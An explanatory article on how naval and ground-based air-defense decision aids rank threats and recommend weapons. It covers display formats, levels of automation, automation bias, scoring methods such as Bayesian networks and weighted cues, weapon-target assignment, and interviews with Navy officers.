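# Ranked threat lists and prioritized weapon options in air-defense and strike decision aids

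## What does a threat evaluation and weapon assignment aid show its operator?

A threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA) aid is software that helps a military crew judge which approaching aircraft, missiles or ships are dangerous and decide which weapons to use against them. Warships and ground-based air-defense units use these aids, and strike controllers have related tools for matching weapons to targets. Many of the aids compute a priority for each item and list the most urgent first. Working down the list saves the operator time if the order is right, but if it is wrong, the crew may spend its few minutes on the wrong aircraft.

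On a warship, the crew evaluates threats and assigns weapons in the combat information center, where it also tracks what is around the ship. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes a typical US Navy center as having more than 20 consoles and up to eight interface formats, with people still copying critical data by hand onto a whiteboard or notepad. The main decisions are made by the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's sensors and weapons on the commanding officer's behalf. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an experiment in which six pairs of these officers worked through simulated air-defense scenarios. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and contained 11 to 14 contacts of interest, plus numerous background contacts.

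A *track* is a radar or sensor contact that the system numbers and follows. A *cue* is a piece of data about a track, such as its altitude, speed or country of origin, that helps indicate how dangerous it is. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to identify one track and infer its intent. For fourteen tracks, the officer would have to consider nearly 170 values, many of them changing. Few of these values are enough on their own to show whether a track is a threat. For example, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat and one below 10,000 feet is more worrying, but many aircraft fly in between.

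Two disasters made the problem a research priority for the US Navy. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark judged an inbound aircraft harmless and did not engage it, and 37 crew members died in the attack that followed. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the crew mistook for an attacker, killing all 290 people on board. The team on the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's data tapes later showed it was climbing. Their displays did not keep earlier altitudes, so anyone who wanted the trend had to remember the last reading and subtract it from the current one. The Navy responded with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program on displays and training for such decisions. Its prototype decision aid graphed each track's recent behavior.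 It also ranked the most threatening tracks, using an algorithm that experienced Navy personnel found too simple.

### Two different rankings

*Threat evaluation* means judging how dangerous each track is to the ship, base or other asset the crew is defending. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, report that analysts usually divide this judgment into capability and intent. Capability is easier to judge and depends on factors such as the track's weapons, its distance and the size of its formation. Intent is what the pilot means to do, which a crew can only infer from signs such as heading, altitude or the switching on of a fire-control radar.

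*Weapon assignment* means deciding which weapon to use against which target. The defender's own weapons are ranked by how well each one suits the task. Someone must first establish whether a weapon can engage the target at all, a step that Irandoust and Benaskeur call engageability assessment in *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*.

A TEWA aid may rank threats by danger, weapons by fit, or both. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* describes software that gives every aircraft a threat value and then uses those values to propose engagements. Some aids assign weapons one threat at a time, starting with the highest priority, so a mistake near the top of the threat list also affects which track is considered first for the best weapon. An aid can also rank weapons without ranking threats. For example, a controller who redirects Tomahawk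 cruise missiles in flight already has a target and only needs to know which missile suits it.

### Four tracks in five formats

In this invented example, a ship is following four tracks, and its TEWA aid has turned the cues for each into a threat score between 0 and 1. Tracks 2063, 2041 and 2078 are closing on the ship and score 0.71, 0.69 and 0.40. Track 2057 is flying away and scores 0.12. The aid can show these results to the operator in quite different forms.

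| Format | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Ranked list | 1. Track 2063; 2. Track 2041; 3. Track 2078; 4. Track 2057 |
| Filtered list (closing tracks only, by track number) | Track 2041; Track 2063; Track 2078 |
| Single recommendation | Track 2063 |
| Category labels | Track 2041 High; Track 2057 Low; Track 2063 High; Track 2078 Medium |
| Numerical confidence | Track 2063: threat 0.71, confidence 55%; Track 2041: 0.69, 90%; Track 2078: 0.40, 80%; Track 2057: 0.12, 95% |

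A *ranked list* shows items in the order of priority the machine has computed. The naval version, the *track priority list*, runs from the most to the least threatening track. The operator can see at a glance where to look first and what comes next. The list doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Tracks 2063 and 2041 differ by 0.02, which could easily be sensor noise, and tracks 2041 and 2078 differ by 0.29, but both pairs appear one line apart. The list also omits the reasons for the order, though the designer can supply them elsewhere. Liebhaber and Feher proposed a second window that lists the evidence behind the selected track's score.

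A *filtered list* contains every item that meets some basic requirement, without ranking them. In the example, the track must be closing on the ship. The operator knows that all three tracks on the list meet this requirement, but the crew must compare them without help. The list omits track 2057 because it is flying away. This is convenient as long as the track keeps flying away, but a badly chosen requirement could hide a threat.

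A *single recommendation* shows only the option the machine rates best. It is the quickest display in the table to read, but it also leaves out the most. An operator who sees only "2063" cannot tell whether that track ranked first by a wide margin or a narrow one. In this case, another track was within 0.02 of ranking first.

*Category labels* sort the tracks into a few bands, here with boundaries at one third and two thirds. They show that tracks 2063 and 2041 belong together and well apart from the rest, which the ranked list does not show. They give no order within a band, and a track's label can depend heavily on where the boundaries are set. If the upper boundary moved to 0.70, track 2041 would drop to Medium with no change in the aircraft itself. Air-defense officers who spoke to Liebhaber and Feher still preferred High, Medium and Low to numbers. They thought three levels were enough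 and that a number implied more precision than a threat judgment has. These were opinions about a display, however, and a crew may prefer a format without making better decisions with it.

The last row adds a *confidence annotation*, which is a number, word or bar showing how much confidence the machine assigns to an item. This is easy to confuse with the threat score. The score of 0.71 measures how dangerous track 2063 appears to be, whereas the 55% beside it indicates how far to rely on that score, which may be based on patchy data. An officer could reasonably turn to track 2041 first because its score is almost as high and much more certain. Another could just as reasonably start with track 2063 because it needs more investigation. The percentage alone doesn't show which officer is right, which cues are weak, or what the 55% measures. It might be the chance that the whole assessment is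 correct, or that the true score lies within some margin of 0.71.

Designers can combine these formats. Liebhaber and Feher sketched a priority window that lists tracks in ranked order, each with a category label, track number, bearing and platform type. The algorithm rates threat from 1 to 7, but the window shows the operator this rating only as High, Medium or Low.

### How much of the decision the machine takes over

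Researchers describe displays like these by their *level of automation*, meaning how much of a decision the machine takes over, on a scale from none to all. The best-known scale has ten levels and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, applied a later version of it to air defense. In paraphrase, it runs as follows:

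1. The operator does everything, with no help from the machine.
2. The machine presents the full set of options.
3. The machine cuts the options down to a few.
4. The machine suggests one option.
5. The machine carries out its suggestion if the operator agrees.
6. The machine carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The machine acts, and always informs the operator afterwards.
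8. The machine acts, and informs the operator only on request.
9. The machine acts, and its program determines whether the operator hears of it.
10. The machine acts alone and takes no account of the operator.

A single recommendation is at level 4. A filtered list is at level 2 if the filter removes only impossible options, and at level 3 if it also removes possible ones. Category labels are at level 2 because every track stays on the screen, but a crew that looks only at the High band is in practice working at level 3. A confidence annotation can accompany any of these and has no level of its own.

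A ranked list does not fit clearly into one level of the scale. It shows all the options, which suggests level 2, but the machine also singles one out by putting it first, which is close to level 4. The levels describe actions, so the scale fits a list of weapon options fairly well and a list of threats only by analogy, because a threat list proposes no action.

Under South African doctrine, as Roux and van Vuuren describe it, a proposed engagement goes ahead only when the fire control operator manually sends an engagement order, which amounts to level 5. Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system can switch from a semi-automatic to an automatic mode, which moves them up the scale. Hawley and colleagues credit the automatic mode with successful engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. They also report an unacceptable number of engagements of friendly forces, which they attribute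 to misclassified tracks.

An automation level number is of little use unless the reader knows which scale it comes from, because authors number the same arrangement differently. Roux and van Vuuren use a five-level scale by the engineer Mica Endsley: manual, advisory, consensual, monitored and fully automated. A machine that acts once the operator consents is at level 5 of the ten-level scale but level 3 of Endsley's. Level 4 on the ten-level scale means that the machine makes a suggestion the operator is free to ignore, while on Endsley's it means that the machine acts unless somebody stops it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) uses yet another taxonomy.

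### Automation bias and anchoring

Designers generally intend the aid's ranking to be one input among others. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence research report, describes an aid whose output the crew would consider alongside its own ranking. The concern is that the crew will never make its own ranking.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it, or despite having such evidence. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In an error of *commission*, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose track 2057, at the bottom of the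 list with 0.12, turns toward the ship and the aid is slow to update. An officer who misses the turn because the list gave no warning has made an error of omission. If track 2063 is an airliner climbing along a commercial air route, an officer who treats it as hostile because it is at the top of the list has made an error of commission.

Skitka measured both in a laboratory study of 80 undergraduates, who steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions,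 although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid's *reliability*, the share of cases in which a machine's recommendation is right. They put it at about 82 percent, when it was 94 percent for the instructions the aid gave, so blind trust is a poor explanation for the new mistakes the aid caused. The group with the aid still did better across all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the group without it. The aid was worth having despite the new mistakes, at least for students on a simple task where it was usually right. Naval officers are trained to distrust a single source, so the students' error rates should not be applied directly to them.

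*Anchoring* is staying too close to the first value or option seen when judging later evidence. A shipmate's early report of "probable hostile" can anchor an officer just as a machine's score of 0.71 can. Something similar appeared in the studies that Liebhaber and Feher review, in which Navy air-defense personnel rated aircraft themselves. The participants formed an early idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at and fitted conflicting data into it. They showed no sign of switching to a different idea.

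Anchoring and automation bias also differ in how the person uses the evidence. An anchored officer looks at the later cues but adjusts the estimate too little, say from 0.71 to 0.60 when the cues justify 0.20. An officer with automation bias may never open the cues, or may read them correctly and still defer to the machine. The two biases are hard to tell apart with a ranked list because the first item is both what the operator sees first and the machine's top recommendation. An experimenter could separate them by varying the item's position and the machine's recommendation independently. Operators who favor the top item even when they know the order is random cannot be deferring to the machine, while a preference for the machine's recommendation wherever it appears on the screen cannot be due to its position.

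## How does the machine put threats and weapons in order?

A TEWA aid computes a number for each track or weapon and sorts the list by it. The quality of the list therefore depends on what the number measures and how well the aid can estimate it. For threats, the number may be the time left to act, a weighted score built from cues, or a probability of attack. These measures can rank the same aircraft differently.

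### Time left to act

Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, interviewed 16 US Navy commanding officers and tactical action officers about a prototype from the TADMUS program. Some of them explained that Aegis, the combat system of the Navy's main air-defense ships, then ordered tracks by the last opportunity to engage, so the top track was the one the ship had the least time left to engage.

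Developers usually keep the inner workings of TEWA systems secret, as Roux and van Vuuren point out, but a made-up example shows the basic principle. A ship's interceptor flies at 1,000 meters per second, leaves the launcher 10 seconds after the order, and has to hit its target at least 5 km from the ship. The order must therefore go out at least 15 seconds before the target comes within 5 km. Three tracks are heading straight for the ship.

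| Track | Distance | Speed | Reaches 5 km line in | Time left to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 60 km | 600 m/s | 92 s | 77 s |
| Airliner | 30 km | 230 m/s | 109 s | 94 s |
| Strike aircraft | 40 km | 250 m/s | 140 s | 125 s |

Ordering by time puts the missile first even though it is the farthest away. This is a sensible way to schedule shots because a crew that misses the deadline can no longer take the shot.

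The airliner comes second, however, because the calculation doesn't include identity. One commanding officer told Rummel that he never used the Aegis priority list because ordering by last opportunity was useless in ambiguous scenarios. He also objected that crews usually don't know the range at which a track can release its weapons. In the example, if the strike aircraft carries a missile with a range of 30 km, the crew will want to stop it before it gets that close. The aircraft will reach the 30 km line in 40 seconds, and the interceptor also needs 40 seconds, including the launch delay. The time left to fire drops from 125 seconds to zero, so the strike aircraft moves from last place to first, even though the radar data are the same.

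Two of Rummel's officers wanted tracks ordered by a combination of the last opportunity to engage, the track's identity, and the time until it could release its weapons. One of them proposed ranking identities from hostile through assumed enemy and unevaluated to assumed friend. This would move the airliner down the list if the crew had identified it correctly, but it would also move down an attacker that the crew had mistaken for a friend.

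Another solution is to handle danger and time separately. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes a Navy prototype that ranked all tracks by the threat they posed to the whole force. Officers used this ranking to choose which tracks to assess. A separate scheduling function estimated how long a ship had before its chances against a given threat began to fall.

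Public documents on the US Army's Patriot system give less detail about the ordering rule. *FM-44-15-1*, a 1987 Army manual, describes a battery that ranks targets by priority for engagement in both automatic and semi-automatic mode. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Army no longer uses the automatic mode because of past attacks on friendly forces. In semi-automatic mode, the system classifies tracks and recommends actions, and a human operator decides whether to take them.

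### Weighted rules over cues

Ranking by time to act leaves out most of the cues an officer would consider. A weighted rule can include them. The designer converts each cue to a common scale, such as 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight that reflects its importance, and adds the results.

Suppose an aid uses only closeness and identity. Track P is close to the ship (0.9) but looks civilian (0.3). Track Q is farther away (0.4) but probably military (0.9). If closeness has a weight of 0.6 and identity 0.4, P ranks first with 0.66 against 0.60. If the designer swaps the weights, Q ranks first with 0.70 against 0.54. The data are the same in both cases, so the order depends on a judgment the designer made long before the tracks appeared. Liebhaber and Feher based their algorithm on the judgments of naval officers, so at least its cues are likely to matter to the people who will read the list.

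A crew can check a weighted score by hand, but its main weakness is that a plain sum treats each cue separately. The sum adds the same amount for low altitude whether an aircraft is closing fast or has just taken off from a nearby airfield, although low altitude is alarming only in the first case. Designers can deal with this by writing if-then rules for combinations of cues. Fuzzy rules also let a condition be partly true, so an aircraft at 10,100 feet counts as almost as low as one at 9,900 feet instead of falling on the other side of a sharp boundary.

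### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network uses probabilities instead of weights. It is a diagram that links causes to their effects, with the probability of each effect given its cause. The aid enters the sensor observations and works backward to the probable cause. In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) built an air-defense system this way. The method allows the system to handle imperfect observations.

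Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 unidentified aircraft in an area are hostile. Of the hostile ones, 80% descend toward the ship, compared with 10% of the others. So 16 hostile aircraft and 98 harmless ones descend. If the aid detects a descent, the probability that the aircraft is hostile rises from 2% to 14%.

Now suppose that the aid has only a crew member's report of a descent, not a direct measurement, and that such reports are right 90% of the time. The probability of hostility is then about 8%. If five people independently report a descent, it rises to 14%, and more reports would not raise it further, because they make it nearly certain that the aircraft is descending but most descending aircraft are harmless. A cruder method that counted each report as separate evidence of hostility would give 96%. On the Vincennes, five people reported a descent that was not taking place. Their mistakes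 may well have had a common source. If so, the five reports should count for even less, and the designer would have to build that link into the network too.

The network also handles missing data more easily than a weighted sum does. If the altitude is unknown, the network uses the remaining evidence, whereas a weighted sum needs some value to fill the gap.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. If 20% of aircraft were hostile instead of 2%, the same observed descent would imply a 67% chance that the aircraft is hostile instead of 14%. Attacks are rare, so designers have few real cases to learn from, and the right starting figure can change with the region and the political situation. Roux and van Vuuren add that threat evaluation is hard to model because the relevant evidence can be spread widely over space and time and can matter in unexpected ways, and because nobody has a good model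 of how human intentions produce behavior.

The probability that an aircraft is hostile isn't enough to set its priority, because it leaves out what the aircraft could destroy. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, summarize a 2008 design by Roux and van Vuuren that addresses this. At its most sophisticated level, the design estimates the probability that each aircraft will attack or destroy each defended asset. A second component combines these estimates into one value per aircraft and produces a single ranked list. An officer who sees only the list can't tell whether an aircraft ranks high because it severely endangers one asset or moderately endangers several.

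### Learned scores and how to test them

Some newer methods learn the scoring function from examples. Developers train a neural network on many situations that already have threat scores, until its scores come close to them. The network can then score new tracks very quickly and pick up combinations of cues that nobody wrote a rule for.

If the scores in the training examples come from an older formula, a small error on new examples shows that the network has copied the formula well, including its mistakes, but not that the top track is the most dangerous one. A developer who wants to go beyond the formula needs some outcome for the network to learn from, such as which defended assets survive in a simulated battle. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out assignments in simulation and increasingly selects those that lead to good results, so what it learns depends on how realistically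 the simulated enemy behaves.

In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), Johnson, Green and colleagues considered which of eight AI methods might suit each of 28 steps in a naval engagement. They treat prioritizing the threat and selecting an attack option as separate steps. They scored how well each method fits using their own judgment, so the scores are a guide to what might be worth building, not evidence that a learned ranking beats a hand-made one.

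These methods are hard to test because no instrument measures threat, so there is no true score to compare a ranking with. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, proposed comparing algorithms by survivability instead. But survivability also depends on how the program uses the threat values to assign weapons, so a good threat order can still lead to heavy losses if the weapons are assigned badly.

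### From threats to weapons

The usual mathematical statement of the weapon-target assignment problem is to choose the plan with the smallest value of

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the value of threat *i*, meaning how much it matters to stop it, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *j* kills it. Each factor in the product is the chance that the threat survives one of the weapons assigned to it. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the product is the chance that the threat survives them all. A threat with no weapon assigned keeps its full value. The sum is the expected total value of the threats that survive.

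Consider two threats and two weapons, each of which can be used once:

| | Value | Kill probability, weapon A | Kill probability, weapon B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Threat 2 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A program that works down the threat list assigns weapon A to threat 1 because A is the most effective against it. The expected surviving value of threat 1 is then 10 × 0.1 = 1. Weapon B goes to threat 2, leaving 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, for a total of 8.2. The reverse pairing leaves 10 × 0.2 = 2 for threat 1 and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 for threat 2. Its total of 3.8 is the lowest possible, and less than half the total of the first plan.

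The threat list correctly ranked threat 1 first, since it is the more valuable target. The mistake was choosing its weapon without considering what would remain for threat 2. Weapon B is almost as good as A against threat 1 but nearly useless against threat 2. Using weapon A on threat 1 would make sense only if threat 1 were worth more than 40, over four times as much as threat 2, and the best plan would then be to fire both weapons at it.

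A program that ranks all the weapon-threat pairs and picks the best one first ends up with the same poor plan, because weapon A against threat 1 removes 9 units of expected value, more than any other pair.

A computer can try every plan for two weapons, but if each of 15 weapons can be assigned to any one of 20 threats or held in reserve, there are 21¹⁵ plans, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. Roux and van Vuuren cite a proof that the general problem is NP-complete, which in practice means the time needed to guarantee the best plan can grow extremely fast as weapons and threats are added. Programs that must produce a plan within seconds may therefore use methods that find a good plan quickly but don't guarantee the best one.

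Starý and colleagues write that operational systems often still use simple rules, partly for this reason. They compared one such rule with a weighted score in simulated attacks by 20 threats, including drones, rockets, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile, on a defender with 15 weapons. The simple rule took the closest threat first and gave it the first available weapon that could reach it in time. The weighted score rated each possible pair of threat and weapon on the probability of interception (weighted 0.5), the time available (0.3) and cost efficiency (0.2). Using the score raised average expected kills per attack from 5.91 to 6.54 and cut the cost per expected kill by about 9%.

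The gain is modest, and the simple rule used for comparison was weak because it did not optimize the choice of weapon for each threat. The measure also counts killing a cheap drone the same as killing a ballistic missile. The paper's formulas treat more dangerous threats as harder to intercept, which lowers the score of any weapon paired with them, and none of the three criteria directly rewards stopping the most dangerous threats. The results could therefore be quite different if each kill were weighted by the threat's value, as in the standard problem.

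The same issue arises between ships and batteries. If each one picks its own best target, two may fire at the same missile and leave another alone. *Comparison of TBMD Engagement Coordination Schemes* (2002), an analysis of defense against ballistic missiles, favors a scheme in which each unit estimates its own effectiveness and shares the estimate with the others. All the units then run the same algorithm and arrive at the same plan. In earlier analysis, this worked much better than letting each unit decide for itself.

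A joint plan is harder for an officer to adjust than a ranked list. The plan gives weapon B to threat 1 because of threat 2, but the line for threat 1 doesn't show that reason. An officer who looks only at that line will see that A has the higher kill probability and may well overrule the machine, which brings back the plan that leaves 8.2. Sometimes there is also no single best plan. Lötter and van Vuuren (2016), in *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*, give their model three objectives. A plan can be better on one objective and worse on another, so someone has to decide which matters more before the options can be ranked.

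### What a rank discards

A ranked list doesn't show the gaps between scores, as the four-track example showed, and two close scores can easily come out in the wrong order. Suppose the true scores of tracks 2063 and 2041 are 0.71 and 0.69, and the aid's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The true gap is only 0.02, so the aid will put the two tracks in the wrong order about 39% of the time.

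Tracks 2041 and 2078 are 0.29 apart, so errors of the same size would make the aid reverse them only about twice in 100,000 cases. The list makes both orders look equally certain. Two tracks would have to be about 0.12 apart for the chance of a wrong order to fall to 5%.

These figures hold only if the two errors are independent. If a fault in the ship's radar raises both scores together, it has little effect on their order. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the chance of a reversal drops from 39% to about 19%. But the standard deviation covers only random error. If the designer chose the wrong weights, the order can be wrong every time, even without noise. Johnson and colleagues note that each step in an engagement can add to the uncertainty from the step before, so the error in a final score may be considerably larger than the error in any one sensor.

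Ranking two nearly equal tracks in the wrong order may do little harm, because either would be a reasonable place to start. The error becomes harmful when the crew or the next program uses the ranking for more than deciding where to start, for example to give the top track first choice of weapons.

### Changes of order and missing facts

Scores change as new data arrive, so tracks with close scores can swap places often. If each update brought independent errors of the size just described, tracks 2063 and 2041 would swap places at almost half of all updates, even with no change in either aircraft. Real tracking software smooths its measurements over time, so the order would change less often. A designer can also require a track to lead by a minimum margin before it moves up.

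Both measures make the list slower to respond when an aircraft actually turns toward the ship. Delay was already a problem in older systems. One of Rummel's officers said an earlier priority list was too slow and never up to date, which spoiled its usefulness. When two tracks swap places, the crew cannot tell from the list alone whether an aircraft has maneuvered, a better measurement has come in, or the scores have just fluctuated.

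Weapon plans can change even more abruptly. In the example with weapons A and B, the best plan stays the same while B's kill probability against threat 2 is below about 0.69. Above that, the best plan assigns A to threat 1 and B to threat 2, so a small change in one estimate can redirect both weapons.

Some relevant facts are left out of the score. Suppose a voice message reports that an airliner has engine trouble and will descend toward the coast near the ship. An aid that scores speed, altitude, distance and heading has no input for this, so as the airliner descends, the algorithm moves it up the list, as designed. Software that can read messages might extract the fact, but the scoring model would still need a variable for it and a rule for how much it should count.

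Planning staffs have more time to take in such reports. *The Prototype Area Air Defense Commander Capability* (Prosser, Dennehy and colleagues, 2002) describes a system for deciding where to station air-defense units across a theater of operations. Its 13-member planning team included three intelligence officers and an information manager who sorted what came in by e-mail, voice and liaison officers. When the data changed, the team could produce a new plan in minutes instead of hours or days.

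The commanding officer who never used the Aegis list suggested a way to get such knowledge into the aid during an engagement. The crew would choose the priority tracks themselves and enter the weapons each might carry and its assumed intent, and the system would recommend actions from these entries. The crew could then add information from a late report, as long as it concerned weapons or intent. But they would have more to type at the busiest moment, and the recommendations would only be as good as their assumptions.

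## Do naval officers agree with the machine's order?

Rummel interviewed 16 officers about a planned TADMUS display, including the commanding officer who wanted to choose priority tracks by hand. Seven were commanding officers and nine were tactical action officers, and on average they had stood watch in those roles for nearly four years. Rummel showed them still pictures of a track priority list. Each line gave a track's number, up to three guesses at the pilot's intent, the next action and the seconds left to take it. Rummel says the lines follow "operational priority" but gives no formula for it. Only five officers said how to order the tracks, and no two gave quite the same answer.

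| Officer | Preferred order |
|---|---|
| Commanding officer A | Last opportunity to engage, as in Aegis |
| Commanding officer B | The track's weapon release range and flight profile |
| Commanding officer C | No automatic order; the crew picks the tracks |
| Commanding officer D | The rule matters little if the list has room for every important track; latest time to launch is acceptable |
| Tactical action officer | Identity, time until the track can release its weapons, and last opportunity to engage, allowing for the region and the political situation |

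The table follows Rummel's interview notes, which his summary simplifies slightly. In the summary, he credits B with the same combination as the tactical action officer and says A recommended the Aegis rule, but in the notes A only states what the rule was. The officers also described the existing Aegis list differently. A and C said it ranked tracks by the last opportunity to engage, while the tactical action officer said it ranked them largely by "time on top", which presumably means how soon a track would be over the ship.

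These disagreements are about rules, and different rules can produce the same order. Rummel did not give the officers a set of tracks to rank, so his interviews can't show how often their lists would have differed. A hostile missile one minute away would top nearly any list. A slow helicopter is harder to place, and one commanding officer called helicopters the most problematic contacts in the Persian Gulf. A slow helicopter ranks low by last opportunity to engage, but near the top by weapon release range if it carries a missile that can already reach the ship.

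The order may matter less when every important track is on the screen, as commanding officer D said, but this depends on how people read the list. One tactical action officer expected to start below the top line, because he would already be dealing with the top track and would want to know whom to worry about next. A swap between second and third place would make little difference to him. Another commanding officer called the list the key window and expected to go straight from it to the recommended response, so a bad order could do much more harm to his decisions.

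### Objections to automatic priority

Some officers doubted priority lists for reasons that a better formula would not necessarily address. One reason was delay, which had spoiled an earlier list. A missile flying at 600 meters per second covers 6 km in ten seconds, so even a short delay can make a list misleading. Rummel thought slow updates limited the Aegis list too. He recommended balancing the number of factors in the formula against the time needed to process them, so that the top tracks would be within one or two places of their correct rank.

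That tolerance is generous, since the most urgent track could appear third. It also makes sense only if somebody knows the correct rank, and the officers' answers give little reason to think anyone does.

Commanding officer C considered any automatic order meaningless when weapon ranges were unknown. A program can assume a range, but in his experience such assumptions were usually too pessimistic to be useful. For example, if three unidentified aircraft are 25, 30 and 35 km from the ship and the program assumes that each carries a missile with a range of 40 km, it treats all three as able to fire immediately. The time until weapon release is then zero for each aircraft, so the program cannot use it to rank them.

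His objection is strongest for rules that rely on the enemy's weapon range. The last opportunity to engage depends on the defender's own weapons, which the crew knows, but the crew must still decide how close it can safely let the track come. Rummel replied that researchers would have to check whether automatic ordering could work, and should develop C's manual method if it could not.

Commanding officer A objected to reading a list at all. He wanted officers to watch the map display so that they wouldn't lose the overall picture by concentrating on one track. He called people who look at text and numbers "dangerous to their own guys". The tactical action officer in the table added that the map shows which friendly forces are near enough to deal with a problem. Rummel conceded that the prototype's logic centered on its own ship and ignored help from others. If a friendly fighter is already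 escorting the most dangerous aircraft, the crew may do better to start with the second most dangerous one.

Most of the 16 officers liked the idea of a priority list, even though they did not agree on what should be at the top of it. Each officer rated two versions of the list. Taking the higher of each officer's two ratings, the average fell between "useful" and "very useful", closer to "very useful".

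### What experienced personnel look at

Experienced Navy personnel found the ranking algorithm in a later version of the TADMUS aid too simple. Liebhaber and Feher report this without listing the reviewers' reasons, but they say the developers had done very little research into how people assess threats. The officers Rummel interviewed about an earlier design wanted a list to draw on more kinds of data, which suggests some likely gaps in the later algorithm.

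Between 1999 and 2002, Liebhaber and colleagues studied how experienced personnel judge an aircraft, then built an algorithm from the results. They started with interviews and task analysis, then ran experiments and modeled the judgment process. The participants averaged three and a half years at sea in air-defense roles on Aegis ships. They were probably less senior than Rummel's officers, who averaged 18 years of service.

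The researchers identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13 to assess an aircraft. They gave each cue a weight based on how often participants used it and how early they turned to it. Six cues stood out, in this order:

1. The country the aircraft probably came from
2. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, which a transponder on the aircraft sends out
3. Intelligence reports
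4. Altitude
5. Closeness to a commercial air route
6. Radar emissions, which help show what type of radar it carries

Most of these cues help establish what the aircraft is. The other twelve include its distance, heading, closest point of approach and position relative to its own weapon range. The rules that Rummel's officers proposed relied heavily on these four.

The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because they were answering different questions. Liebhaber's participants rated how threatening an aircraft was, while Rummel's officers discussed which track should come first on a list. A hostile bomber 200 km away may be more threatening than an unidentified aircraft at 20 km, but the crew may still need to deal with the nearer one first. A list sorted by Liebhaber's ratings would therefore rank aircraft more by how suspicious they are than by how soon the crew must deal with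 them.

Some of the disagreement is about the cues themselves. One of Rummel's officers considered intelligence hardly useful and would have dropped it from a display of identification cues. Another warned that an enemy can easily fake the simpler IFF signals. On Liebhaber's list, IFF is the second most important cue and intelligence is the third. When Rummel asked his officers which features of a track mattered to them, most mentioned altitude and movement, but he found no common set beyond those two.

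A cue's weight reflects how early and often people consult it, not how many points it adds to the threat rating. People may consult a cue early and often because it is informative or because it is easy to find.

Participants used different but overlapping sets of cues depending on what kind of aircraft they thought they were looking at. Liebhaber and Feher call each set a *template*. A template for an airliner, for example, contains the relevant cues, the expected range of values for each, and a baseline threat rating. The better an aircraft matched its template, the lower the threat rating participants gave it.

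When the data conflicted with the template, participants kept their idea of what kind of aircraft it was. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, they offered an explanation to reconcile the data with the template, such as attributing a low altitude to a faulty reading or supposing that the pilot was diverting to another airport. They still took the conflict into account, since a single unexpected value in one of the six main cues was often enough to change the threat rating.

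### How the algorithm computes a rating

Liebhaber and Feher designed their model to follow this human process. They did not aim for the most efficient calculation, or for one that matched official Navy procedure. In outline, it works like this:

1. The program starts with a template for the assumed type of aircraft and takes its baseline threat rating.
2. It reads the six critical cues and moves the rating up or down according to the value of each.
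3. It also compares each value with the range in the template. A value outside the range reduces the "fit" between aircraft and template by the weight of that cue.
4. If all six values are as expected, the program stops.
5. If any value is unexpected, the program goes on to the template's other cues. It keeps adjusting the rating and the fit until the fit returns to 100% or no cues are left.

The researchers took the size of each adjustment from experienced participants. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8, which is nearly a third of the range of the algorithm's 1-to-7 scale.

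However, speed is not one of the six critical cues, so the program considers it only if one of those cues is unusual. Suppose the program treats two aircraft as airliners, and both fly at 500 knots. The template expects an altitude of at least 20,000 feet. One aircraft is at 20,100 feet and the other at 19,900, and their other critical cues are normal. For simplicity, assume that the baseline is 2.0 and that the six critical cues leave it unchanged for both. The program stops at 2.0 for the higher aircraft. For the lower one it continues, and if speed is the next cue, the rating rises to 3.8.

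The 200-foot difference in altitude adds almost two points to the lower aircraft's rating, although both aircraft are equally fast. If three other tracks had ratings of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, the lower aircraft would rank above all of them and the higher one below. All the numbers except the speed adjustment are invented, and a designer could smooth out the boundary. But the jump follows from the stopping rule, which makes much more sense for a busy person than for a computer that can read 18 values almost instantly.

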